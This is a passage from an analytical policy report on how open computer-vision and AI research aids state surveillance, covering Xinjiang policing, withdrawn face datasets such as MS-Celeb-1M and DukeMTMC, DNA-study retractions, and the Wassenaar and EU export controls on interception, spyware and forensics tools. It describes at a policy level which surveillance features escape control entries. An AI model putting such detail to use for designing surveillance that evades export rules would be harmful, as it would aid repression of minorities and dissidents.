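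That evidence reaches the fifth grade, harm, which none of the datasets or published models has reached. Vision research also had little to do with Qabylqai's detention, which required only software that matched travel records and a list of suspicious behaviours. A former police officer found that cameras in Xinjiang often misidentified people, yet officers were told that "computers cannot lie". Where officials don't care much about mistakes, a more accurate published model makes less difference than its benchmark score suggests.

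American sales slowed sharply from 2019, after sanctions and public outrage over Xinjiang. Chinese companies replaced some of the technology, but procurement records show that Nvidia and Intel chips were still critical to police systems in 2025. Sales have also moved to newer products such as AI services. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which both companies confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because the controls apply to particular organisations and places, and Singapore is not restricted. The investigation does not cover police work, but it shows that a company can sell access to a model without ever publishing its weights.

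### How many months of delay?

The contribution of a publication can be put as a length of time: how many months later would the police have had the same system if the work had stayed unpublished? The answer depends on what else the system needs. Police need a model, photographs to compare with, cameras, software that connects them, and officers. Each of these components can arrive by several routes, such as a published model, a purchase or the vendor's own research. If *t*(*c*, *r*) is the month in which component *c* would arrive by route *r*, the system is ready in month

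*T* = max*c* min*r* *t*(*c*, *r*).

Each component arrives by its fastest route, and the system starts when the last one arrives. The delay is the difference between *T* with the publication and *T* without it.

Suppose a city's vendor could have a good face recognition model in month 6 from published weights, in month 9 from a second published model, in month 14 by licensing a foreign product, or in month 30 by working alone. If everything else is ready by month 4, the system starts in month 6. It starts 3 months later without the first publication, 8 months later without either publication, and 24 months later if foreign companies also refuse to sell. But if the cameras won't be ready until month 18, losing both publications causes no delay, and a ban on sales as well delays the system by 12 months rather than 24.

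Nobody knows how much sooner open research allowed states to deploy surveillance systems. In Xinjiang, the authorities installed millions of cameras, wired over 7,000 police outposts and recruited nearly 100,000 officers, and they began using the system while it was still making obvious errors. They were therefore probably not waiting for more accurate face recognition, and a somewhat worse model might not have delayed them at all.

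The evidence on substitutes also suggests that withholding a single publication would cause only a short delay. NtechLab trained its winning MegaFace model on private photographs. The developer of the Llama-based Qianyue monitoring tool mentioned Qwen in other work, and could probably have switched to another model within days if Meta had never published Llama. Developers can also extract abilities from unpublished American models, for example by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

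Kalluri and colleagues cite an estimate that patents in young fields typically appear three to four years after the papers they cite, and their own data fit it. That lag includes the patent office's processing time, and it does not show how long the inventors would have needed without the paper, which is harder to find out. Landasoft's history is more useful. The company went from reselling i2 to showing its own version within about four years of IBM's purchase of i2, although i2 was commercial software and not an open publication. Keeping a method out of journals does little if a company sells a product that contains it.

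The longest delay on record is for chips. Chinese police systems still depended on American designs about six years after the 2019 sanctions, much longer than anyone would need to replace one face dataset. A fair guess from this evidence is that withholding a single dataset or model would have delayed a large Chinese vendor by weeks or a few months. If Western laboratories had kept all their general vision research secret, the delay might have run to years, though that is even more of a guess. Small vendors and poorer states would have been delayed longer in both cases because they have fewer alternatives.

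### Supplier of surveillance or shared resource

Kalluri and colleagues argue that the whole field contributes to surveillance, not just a few rogue groups. At 74% of the institutions and in 83% of the countries they studied, most of the papers cited by patents were cited by at least one surveillance patent. They also argue that the surveillance uses were not accidental, because researchers and inventors themselves named those uses. Kalluri told 404 Media that using "object" to mean a human "was not a default phenomenon". Jathan Sadowski, commenting in *Nature*, sees an "intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by the military, police and companies, according to Nature Asia.

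The percentages for institutions and countries share the weakness of the word list, since an ordinary paper cited by several patents has a good chance of being counted. The argument about the field as a whole is stronger than the statistics behind it. Any one researcher's refusal to publish may have almost no effect, because a colleague publishes something similar. But researchers together supply the methods that vendors use, so the combined effect of publishing can be large.

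Defenders of openness point to other uses of the same methods. Nature Asia lists driverless cars, robotics, protein design and climate modelling among the uses of computer vision. Acharya and colleagues note that shops count crowds to measure their trade and that authoritarian governments count them to watch gatherings. Detecting a fake face protects a bank customer from fraud but can also expose a journalist trying to hide. Since the most useful research is general, it would be hard to keep it from companies that sell to police without also keeping it from hospitals and carmakers.

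Openness can help people defend themselves, though the evidence for this is thinner. Acharya and colleagues think researchers may find easy ways to help people evade face recognition. Kalluri and colleagues looked for technology that left personal data entirely under the control of the person concerned, and found none in their sample of 200 documents. But the sample contained only patents and papers that patents cite, and work that helps people avoid cameras may seldom lead to patents because it has few commercial buyers.

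The argument that openness allows outside audit is stronger. Adam Harvey could trace face datasets to the laboratories of Hikvision and SenseTime because the companies' engineers published papers. Because research groups publish error rates, anyone can estimate how many innocent people a face-recognition system will flag. Kalluri and colleagues could not have made their case against the field without three decades of public papers and patents. If vision research had moved into company laboratories, vendors with money and police data would have carried on more slowly, but outsiders could no longer have seen most of what those vendors were learning to do.

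## Can researchers and publishers prevent or undo such uses?

Researchers can decide what to publish, who can access it and on what terms, and journals can retract papers. None of this needs a new law, and export law mostly exempts published research. These measures have had some effect on universities and journals, which care about their reputations, but much less on companies and police forces that want the technology, because copies and substitutes are easy to find.

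### Before release

University ethics boards are the oldest check on research with people, but they mostly consider how researchers treat their subjects, not what others later do with the results. Duke's board approved the filming of students on certain conditions, which the researchers then broke. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, a 2021 Princeton study by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, calls such boards an "imperfect fit" for research that centres on datasets.

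Peng and his co-authors would give more responsibility to the committees that choose papers for conferences. A committee could require authors to name every dataset they used, justify the choice, certify that they had followed its terms and check whether its creators had withdrawn it. More tentatively, Peng and his co-authors also suggest that researchers submit a plan for a dataset before they collect anything. NeurIPS already had ethics guidelines on datasets, but other leading conferences were accepting papers that used withdrawn data. In an earlier account of the same research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted 135 papers that used the Duke footage after its withdrawal, many of them at prestigious venues such as CVPR and AAAI.

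Reviewers also have to guess how a dataset might be used years later. A reviewer in 2007 would have had little reason to worry about police use of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face dataset from that year, because it was too hard for the software of its day. By 2010 the best system correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person 84.5% of the time, and by 2021 the best system was right 99.9% of the time. Commercial systems produced three of the 38 results listed on the dataset's website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 listed after 2016.

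Requiring people to apply for a dataset allows someone to review each request before releasing the data. Peng and colleagues recommend case-by-case decisions for riskier datasets, and simple agreement to terms of use for the rest. The list of people who requested MegaFace doesn't show whether anyone was refused. WebFace42M, a newer collection of 42 million face images, is licensed through an official distributor, and *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) used a copy obtained that way. The people in the pictures still have no part in this process. According to *TransFIRA+* (2026), WebFace12M, a smaller version, consists of web images that its makers collected without individual consent. A vendor that shares a laboratory with a university, as SenseTime did in Hong Kong, can also get around an application process because the university can apply.

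Staged release means publishing a weaker version of a model first and the full version later, once the developer has seen what people do with the weaker one. It suits misuse that shows up in public, such as spam. Police rarely reveal what software they run, so a developer could notice no misuse and release the full model even though police agencies were already using the weaker one. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which staged release kept a model from a surveillance vendor.

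### Licences that forbid a use

Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on it, and only three kept that restriction. The other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use, so a company could download a trained model without obtaining the pictures or agreeing to Microsoft's terms.

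It is unclear whether that breaks the original licence. In one of the online discussions the Princeton team collected, a person wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, thought a model's weights might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use" but said there was no definitive answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that 14 discussion threads are weak evidence of what companies do. But MegaFace is a similar case. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that 69% of the dataset's images had licences barring commercial use, and companies obtained it anyway.

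A ban on commercial use, like the one in the Duke licence, is also the wrong tool for preventing police surveillance, because a police force is not a business. Some newer licences explicitly prohibit the harmful uses. The creators of i-CIR, a dataset for searching images with a picture and a few words, prohibit anyone from using it to identify or profile a person or to infer a person's movements or associations. *Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) also describes a form for reporting misuse and a commitment to test regularly for ways to re-identify people. These measures are about as much as a dataset's creators can do, but they depend on someone noticing and reporting misuse.

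The best-known test of a use restriction involves the Chinese military. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. Daily Maverick carried the story as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). According to Mobile World Live, six researchers from three institutions had described the tool in a paper that June. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. The researchers started from an early Llama model with 13 billion weights and trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

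Meta said that using Llama for military purposes violates its terms and, according to Mobile World Live, rejected the allegation. Either way, Meta could not take the model back. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes the same point about the ban on military use in Llama 3's policy. The case became public because the researchers published a paper.

ChatBIT is a military tool, and the paper is evidence of training (the second grade), not of use in the field. Even so, a licence would be no stronger against domestic surveillance. Meta could in theory sue, but a Chinese military institute has little to fear from an American lawsuit. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters that he did not see how China could be kept out, in a version of the story that Profit published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. A licence may have more force with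 a vendor that sells in Europe or wants Western investors, though there is little evidence either way.

### What happened to the withdrawn datasets

MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC went offline between April and June 2019 (accounts of the month differ), after Adam Harvey and the Financial Times had drawn attention to them. Neither withdrawal came with a clear instruction to stop using the data. The Irish Times reported that Microsoft had retired its site "because the research challenge is over". Carlo Tomasi apologised for the Duke footage, but no official notice about the dataset included his apology. The licences disappeared along with the websites, so anyone who found a copy of MS-Celeb-1M could no longer look up its terms.

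Copies were soon circulating again. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* records that by 10 June people had downloaded the dataset 44 times from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site. For a face-recognition contest that October, organisers from Imperial College London and the InsightFace project supplied 25 gigabytes of faces cropped from the dataset, and Huawei provided $5,000 in prize money. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used the dataset, and they posted a smaller version of the data online.

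To measure later use of each dataset, Peng and colleagues collected papers that cited it or something derived from it, read a sample of about a fifth of them, and recorded which had actually used the images or a model trained on them.

| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with the images | 5 | 2 |
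| GitHub repositories with models trained on it | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in the one-fifth sample | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying the sample by five gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 and 365 of DukeMTMC. Both figures are probably too low, because nobody has a systematic way to find every derived dataset.

Derived datasets explain most of the continued use. Other researchers had made DukeMTMC-ReID by cutting individual pedestrians out of the Duke video, apparently with an automatic process that reused the original labels. It suited re-identification better than the original footage and became much more popular. Of the 135 later papers in the Princeton team's earlier count, at least 116 used derived datasets. Withdrawing the original did not remove these copies, though the makers of some took theirs down too.

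Researchers are still using and improving the Microsoft images, which the company withdrew in 2019. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) describes a face-recognition model trained on 5.8 million of them, in the cleaned version that ArcFace also used. Neves (2026), in *Different Defects, Different Effects*, removed duplicates and other faults from a later cleaned version so that training takes fewer steps, and plans to release the corrected lists. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) likewise uses DukeMTMC as one of its two main benchmarks, though it mentions Duke's retraction.

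*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, against 21 in the Princeton study. The two teams searched in different ways, which may explain much of the drop. It is more encouraging that Peng and colleagues could find neither the original Duke video nor any model trained on it, since this shows that a withdrawal can remove material if few people have copied it.

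### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Journals have retracted very few papers on recognising ethnicity from faces. In 2024, six years after the Dalian study of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students appeared, the journal that published it issued an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper without retracting it.

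Retractions have been much more common for studies of DNA from Chinese minorities, mainly because of Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium. Chinese police collect Y-chromosome markers, which fathers pass to their sons, so samples from some of the men in an area let them build family trees that cover many more. Moreau found that over 20% of published research on forensic population genetics in China between 2011 and 2018 focused on Uyghurs, who are less than 1% of the population. *Signs of forced consent*, an early 2024 article in Pesquisa FAPESP, reports 30 retractions since 2019 resulting from his work. Moreau and his group had raised concerns about more than a hundred papers, and at least 70 were still under investigation after more than two years.

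Journals varied widely in how long they took to retract papers. *PLOS ONE* retracted a paper on Tibetans within three months of Moreau's complaint. According to The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021), *Human Genetics* took 18 months to retract a study of nearly 38,000 men, and at least nine of the study's 30 co-authors worked for Chinese police departments or academies. *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* took almost three years. *Journal retracts over dozen 'unethical' genetic studies conducted in China* (Sankaran, 2024) reports that Moreau wrote to its editor in March 2021 and that the journal retracted 18 papers in February 2024. Retractions continue, and in November 2025 *Forensic Sciences Research* withdrew a study of Uyghur DNA about two years after its editors learned of the concerns.

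Journals nearly always cited problems with consent or ethics approval as the reason for retraction. *Scientific Reports* retracted a study of four populations in Xinjiang because a police officer may have been present when the team took blood, and two of the researchers disagreed with the decision (Zhan, Adnan and colleagues, *Retraction Note*, 2024). *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted papers because the consent documents didn't match the research. Its notice for a paper on Han Chinese, the country's majority (*Retraction*, 2024), uses the same wording as its notices for papers on minorities.

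Editors can check for consent, so requiring it is a workable rule. The rule does not require them to decide whether a paper helps the police to control a minority, so a study with valid consent forms could be as useful to the police as one without them and stay in print. Moreau wants editors to consider that too, and to refuse research "clearly linked to serious harm". The publisher MDPI examined seven papers that Moreau had questioned and found no ethical fault in any of them.

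Retracting a paper removes very little of what police already have. By the time *Human Genetics* retracted the study, more than two dozen other papers had used its findings, and the men's anonymised profiles were still in a public database in Berlin that police around the world consult. China's police also have their own DNA database, which a journal's retraction doesn't affect.

### Costs of restriction, and what it changes

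Restricting data makes results harder to check. A laboratory that cannot get a dataset can't repeat the experiments or look for bias in the labels. Peng and colleagues cite the worry that datasets behind working systems will vanish before anyone has studied them. Even critics of bad datasets disagree about closing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a huge collection of web images, calls closing such datasets "often a step backwards" because it leaves the underlying problems alone, and prefers a tighter licence. Restriction also favours rich organisations, and Microsoft had released its face dataset partly to help outsiders catch up with Google. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) raises a similar concern that one proposed remedy might make image datasets available only to those who can afford them.

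The more serious objection is that developers can substitute other datasets. WebFace42M covers 2 million people, about 20 times as many as the cleaned Microsoft set, according to *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025). Developers may soon not need photographs of real people. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz and Boutros (2025) reviewed 25 datasets of computer-generated faces, and the best gave 95.67% accuracy, against 94.70% for the real faces in CASIA-WebFace. They present this as a gain for privacy, which it is for the people whose pictures researchers would otherwise have collected. But surveillance vendors can also train on synthetic faces, and those datasets contain no real people with a reason to object.

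Defenders of restriction reply that even weak measures change what institutions are willing to do. In 2016, Moreau asked the European Society of Human Genetics to speak out against a Kuwaiti plan to record the DNA of every citizen and visitor, and the government eventually cancelled the plan after bad publicity. Eight editors of *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* resigned in 2021 over its slow response. Several publishers, including Wiley and MDPI, now require extra scrutiny of research on vulnerable groups. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability, and that risk is enough to put off a cautious university or company.

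The reply holds for universities, publishers and some governments, but it is weaker for the users who matter most here. A large vendor can soon replace any one dataset, and a police ministry doesn't need a journal's approval. Peng and colleagues assume that the people they advise are willing to follow their recommendations, and they leave "callous or malicious users" outside the scope of their proposals.

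## What do the Wassenaar surveillance controls cover, and why were they written that way?

Only governments can forbid a company to deliver a product, and they have tried to do so for surveillance tools mainly through the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Between 2012 and 2019, its 42 members added five kinds of surveillance tool to the list. The entries describe finished systems that hardly anyone buys except police and intelligence agencies. They leave out most of the underlying techniques, because people also use these to run telephone networks and protect computers. One entry still applied to people who find and repair security flaws, and the United States took more than eight years to put it into force.

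### How the Arrangement works

Thirty-three states founded the Arrangement in 1996, according to *General Debate Statement* (2026), a speech by György Molnár, the head of its secretariat. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that members must run national export controls like those of COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western governments kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia has nonetheless been a member from the beginning. Any member can propose a change to the list. Technical experts discuss the proposal, and the plenary, which normally meets once a year in Vienna, adopts it only if every member agrees.

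The Arrangement is not a treaty, and no court enforces it. Members write the list into their own laws at different times, and each decides which licences to grant. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) notes that states differ in how they interpret the entries and in how much evidence they want before they refuse a sale. The Arrangement recommends that members consider the risk of human rights violations when they export weapons, but it makes no such recommendation for dual-use items, which include surveillance tools. A member can therefore license spyware for an abusive police force without going against any Wassenaar guideline on human rights.

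China and Israel are not members, but Israel applies the dual-use list, and at least 21 other non-members have adopted the EU list, which incorporates it. Bromley and Maletta identified 188 companies that make spyware and related tools. Of these, 41 are in non-member states, including 21 in Israel and 10 in China. All 41 except the Chinese companies are in states that apply one of the two lists. The survey relied on public sources, which are scarcer for China and Russia than for Europe, so the real Chinese number is probably higher. Even so, most known vendors are in states that have adopted the surveillance controls.

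### What the Arab uprisings revealed

The surveillance entries are largely a response to the uprisings of 2011. That March, Egyptians who entered the offices of the state security service found an offer from the company Gamma for its spyware, FinFisher. After Tripoli fell in August, reporters found that the Libyan government had monitored internet traffic with a system from the French company Amesys. Bromley and Maletta cite similar reports about Nokia Siemens equipment in Bahrain and an Italian company's monitoring project in Syria. In 2012, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team to attacks on journalists in Morocco and an activist in the United Arab Emirates.

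Governments had few legal means to stop such sales. The Wassenaar list had long covered products with strong encryption, and *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Collin Anderson's study for the digital rights group Access Now, reports that Britain used that rule to control at least one spyware product. The rule applied only because the product happened to encrypt its traffic. It would also cover a harmless product with the same encryption and miss a dangerous one without it.

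Britain then proposed an entry for spyware and France one for internet monitoring, and the plenary adopted both in December 2013. Members had added mobile phone interception the year before. The 2013 entries closely matched the products in the news. Anderson compared the wording with brochures, manuals and technical documents, and found that it covered much of the FinFisher and Hacking Team catalogues and the Eagle system made by Amesys, as well as internet monitoring products from companies such as Siemens, Verint and Narus.

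### Five entries and their tests

| Entry | Added | Kind of tool | Companies making such tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.A.1.f | 2012 | Mobile phone interception | 48 |
| 5.A.1.j | 2013 | Internet surveillance | 22 |
| 4.A.5 and related entries | 2013 | Spyware | 43 |
| 5.D.1.e | 2019 | Monitoring centres | 41 |
| 5.A.4.b | 2019 | Digital forensics | 53 |

The company figures come from Bromley and Maletta and include makers whose products do not meet the entry's technical criteria. Their survey also found 39 makers of lawful interception systems and 11 makers of data retention systems, which store records about a network's users. Neither kind of system has its own entry, though some can be subject to export controls because they use strong encryption.

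In the codes, the number gives the category (4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security), and the letter shows whether the entry covers equipment (A), software (D) or know-how (E). Many other entries on the list set a numerical limit. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies* (2022) controls computers above 70 "weighted teraflops", for example, a measure of calculating speed. No number separates an internet monitoring system used for spying from a phone company's diagnostic equipment, so the surveillance entries list functions and usually cover only products that have several of them.

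The mobile phone entry, 5.A.1.f, covers equipment designed to intercept calls, messages or other data sent by radio between a phone and a mast. It also covers equipment that collects only identifiers, such as the IMSI, the number that identifies a subscriber's SIM card. The entry includes certain selective jammers and equipment designed to detect any of these devices, so selling a detector for police IMSI catchers may require a licence. Equipment for network operators and phone manufacturers is exempt because they have to read signals to test their own products.

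The entry's two interception clauses also exempt equipment specially designed to intercept Wi-Fi. But Bromley and Maletta, following the EU's guidelines, say the entry covers equipment that creates fake Wi-Fi hotspots for surveillance. The two readings are hard to reconcile unless the equipment also does something else on the list, and an exporter might get different answers in different countries.

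The internet surveillance entry, 5.A.1.j, is the narrowest. A system must work on a very large network, such as a country's main internet links, and must do all of the following:

1. analyse traffic at the application layer, where the content of emails, calls and web pages is visible;
2. extract selected content and metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when;
3. index what it extracts;
4. search by "hard selectors", such as a person's name or phone number;
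5. map the relationships of a person or group.

If a vendor sells a state telephone company a system that does only the first four, police can type in a dissident's email address and read her messages, but the system needs no licence under this entry because it does not map her contacts. A filter that only blocks banned websites fails even more of the tests. Anderson found no sign that the entry covers deep packet inspection, which examines the content of passing traffic, or lawful interception systems, whose sale to repressive governments had often caused controversy. Operators also use deep packet inspection to speed up downloads and stop attacks, and vendors in non-member states would have taken the business if members had restricted exports.

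Requiring relationship mapping kept ordinary network equipment out of the entry, since operators don't need to know who their customers' friends are. But it also let vendors easily avoid the control by leaving that feature out. Selling the mapping software separately would be a less reliable way around it, because the entry also covers components specially designed for a listed system. Geedge Networks, whose leaked architecture combined citizens' internet traffic with their social connections, appears to offer much of what the entry describes. It is based in China, the only country with vendors in Bromley and Maletta's survey that applies neither list.

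The two entries added in 2019 deal with what happens after interception. Entry 5.D.1.e covers software for police analysts that searches intercepted communications by hard selectors and then maps the target's contacts or tracks their movements. It applies only if the data came through a "handover interface", which a telephone or internet company uses to answer police requests. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, such an interface checks each request and delivers only the results that fulfil it.

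Oddly, this condition means that 5.D.1.e appears not to cover software that works on data from direct network taps, which security services in some countries use without any company checking their requests. The tapping system itself might meet the tests for internet surveillance. The entry also doesn't cover software that reads public posts, as the Llama-based Qianyue tool reportedly did, or software that uses travel bookings or checkpoint records. But because it covers software "specially designed or modified" for the purpose, a vendor that adapted an open-weight language model to search intercepted messages and map contacts might need a licence for the product, even though anyone could download the original model.

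The forensics entry, 5.A.4.b, covers tools that both get past a device's lock and copy raw data from its memory without going through the operating system. If officers force a detainee to unlock her phone and then copy her messages through its ordinary software, their tool meets neither condition. The entry also exempts tools for jailbreaking, which removes a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone, and tools for reading a memory chip taken out of a device. Under the list, the know-how for making forensic tools needs no licence, unlike the know-how for spyware. The reports of unlicensed forensic tools that Bromley and Maletta cite concern Myanmar.

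### Why the entries describe finished systems

Wassenaar's dual-use list is meant for civilian products that could also strengthen an army. The five kinds of surveillance tool don't fit that description well. Bromley and Maletta call them "single-use" technologies, because companies design them solely for police and intelligence agencies. This made the controls easier to agree on, since a government could support them without burdening its telephone companies, and a vendor could not plausibly claim that its product had another use.

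Most entries also require items to be "specially designed" for their purpose. Anderson explains that the term raises the threshold for control, so a product with an incidental surveillance use is usually not covered. A general face-recognition network or person detector has many uses, so it would probably not qualify as specially designed even if the list had an entry for such software.

Controlling finished systems also has a practical advantage. Anderson points out that they depend on their makers for installation, integration into telephone networks, support and updates. A vendor can notice when a customer moves a system or starts using it differently, and a government can make continued support a condition of the licence. Such a system is harder to resell secretly than a box that works by itself. Published code and model weights do not depend on their makers in this way.

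### The dispute over intrusion software

The spyware entries were the most contentious because they begin with a broad definition. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. One such measure is sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't interfere with the rest of the device. The software must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and software that owners install to find lost devices.

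These entries cover the systems and software that generate, control or deliver intrusion software (4.A.5 and 4.D.4) and the know-how for developing it (4.E.1.c), but not the intrusion software itself. For FinFisher, they cover the server that communicates with infected devices and the tools that infect them, but not the program on the victim's phone. If that program had been controlled, a victim who travelled abroad with an infected phone might have been exporting a controlled item, and an antivirus company would have needed a licence to send a spyware sample to a colleague in another country.

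Security researchers remained worried, and in October 2014 Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and his colleagues argued that the definitions put security research and defence at risk. A researcher in Berlin, for example, might find a flaw in a phone and write an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take control of the device. The exploit defeats the phone's protections and runs instructions from outside, so it fits the definition of intrusion software. If she then emails the manufacturer in California an explanation of how to build it, so that its engineers can fix the flaw, she has exported know-how for developing intrusion software under the wording of 4.E.1.c.

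The same problem affects penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network and find the weak points. The testers' software has to evade detection and defeat protections, because real attackers' software does. A test differs from an attack because the network's owner has given permission, but the definition does not mention permission. It describes what software does, as export lists normally do, so it does not distinguish between programs that do the same thing for opposite purposes.

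Anderson thought careful implementation could avoid the problem. He argued that exploits and vulnerability research were not in themselves intrusion software. Metasploit, a popular penetration testing program, was exempt because it was freely available to the public, and the know-how entry covered only development. His reading was reasonable, and he urged governments to adopt it in their guidance, but its protection depended on each national authority reading the words as he did. In *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) observe that intrusion software is implicitly related to vulnerabilities and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

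The reach of the controls depended heavily on interpretation, as a draft rule from the US Commerce Department showed in May 2015. The draft would have required a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada, and it treated unpublished research on vulnerabilities and exploits as controlled know-how. A multinational company could have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with its own engineers abroad. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. Industry and researchers overwhelmingly opposed the draft, and the department withdrew it. The US government then sought to renegotiate the text of the controls with the other Wassenaar members.

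In 2017 the plenary added notes exempting "vulnerability disclosure", meaning reporting a flaw to people who can fix it, and "cyber incident response", meaning sharing information needed to deal with an attack. The 2013 entries had covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, which could describe many ordinary tools. The 2022 edition uses the narrower term "command and control" instead. It also exempts software that only provides updates, if the system's owner or administrator has authorised them and the result is not itself spyware. This is the only exemption that depends on permission.

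The exemptions for disclosure and incident response apply to know-how and not to the software in 4.D.4, so a program that automatically generates exploits may still need a licence even when its written explanation does not. Authorities can also still check that an exporter has used the exemptions properly. Bromley and Maletta note that the 2017 text does not explicitly exclude penetration testing tools or exploits, and that some governments seem to use the entries to control advanced examples of both. Those governments have a case, because an attacker can repurpose a good testing tool, but a tester with a legitimate client abroad may still have to wait for a licence.

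The Commerce Department published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. It requires licences for the listed tools, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send them to most countries without applying. The exception excludes many government customers in countries that the United States treats as security risks. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission. Whether an export needs a licence therefore depends partly on the customer and the use, which the technical definition could not take into account.

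The internet surveillance entry, adopted at the same plenary as the spyware entries, caused far less trouble because few people outside the surveillance business make anything that meets all five of its conditions. The spyware entries caused trouble because defenders and attackers use the same methods, and because the controls covered know-how as well as products. The dispute therefore does not prove, as some claim, that export controls cannot work for software.

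### The Arrangement since 2022

The pandemic had already interrupted the Arrangement's work before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The late 2022 plenary was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The 2019 plenary was also the last to add a new kind of surveillance tool.

Since the invasion of Ukraine, many members have imposed sanctions on Russia while still needing its agreement to adopt new controls. Bromley and Maletta write that it has reportedly become harder to agree on new entries for important emerging technologies, and they doubt that the Arrangement can now take the lead on surveillance. A 2024 European Commission paper blamed "the blockage by certain members" for the failure to adopt some new controls. Members negotiate in private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed a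 new surveillance entry and failed to get it adopted.

The Arrangement still makes some changes to its control list. The most recent plenary with a published outcome met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, with Russia still among the 42 members. It updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no change to the surveillance entries. The camera changes are in the sensors section, which concerns the performance of equipment rather than the surveillance of people. The next plenary was due in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth year.

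Members that want more controls have begun to work around the need for unanimity. According to Helder's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), the EU's September 2025 list update reflected both decisions and "commitments" under the export control groups. It was the first update to include items that those groups had not formally listed. The September 2026 update again added commitments that EU states had accepted within the Arrangement. The additions reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) include chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits, but no surveillance tools. Governments have so far used the workaround for technologies with clearer military importance.

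Efforts to control spyware have meanwhile moved to a different forum, the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. Its code of practice, adopted in April 2025, commits supporters to use export controls against irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools and look for ways to update the control lists. By March 2026, 27 states had endorsed it, according to Bromley and Brockmann. Officials involved have named three priorities: spyware, hacking for hire, and the vulnerabilities and exploits on which both rely. Wassenaar members and security researchers fought for years over the last of these, and the code does not define which exploits to control. It is also voluntary, and Israel, India, China and Russia are not among its supporters. Israel and India together have 16 of the 43 spyware makers in Bromley and Maletta's survey.

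## What does the EU dual-use regulation require for surveillance technology?

Annex I of Regulation 2021/821 makes the Wassenaar surveillance entries law in all 27 European Union member states. The regulation took effect on 9 September 2021 and replaced one from 2009. Article 5 goes beyond Wassenaar because it can require a licence for an unlisted surveillance tool if the buyer may use it for repression. No entry in Annex I describes face recognition, so EU-wide control over it depends largely on Article 5, and especially on how the article's term "covert" is interpreted.

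### How biometric tools dropped out of the text

*Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology* (Bromley, 2017) reports that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, at first included biometric tools in its definition of surveillance technology. These tools, which recognise people by their faces or other bodily traits, appeared in a draft leaked in summer 2016, along with location trackers and deep packet inspection. Companies and several member states objected, and the Commission left all three out of the proposal it published that September, before the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, began to amend the text.

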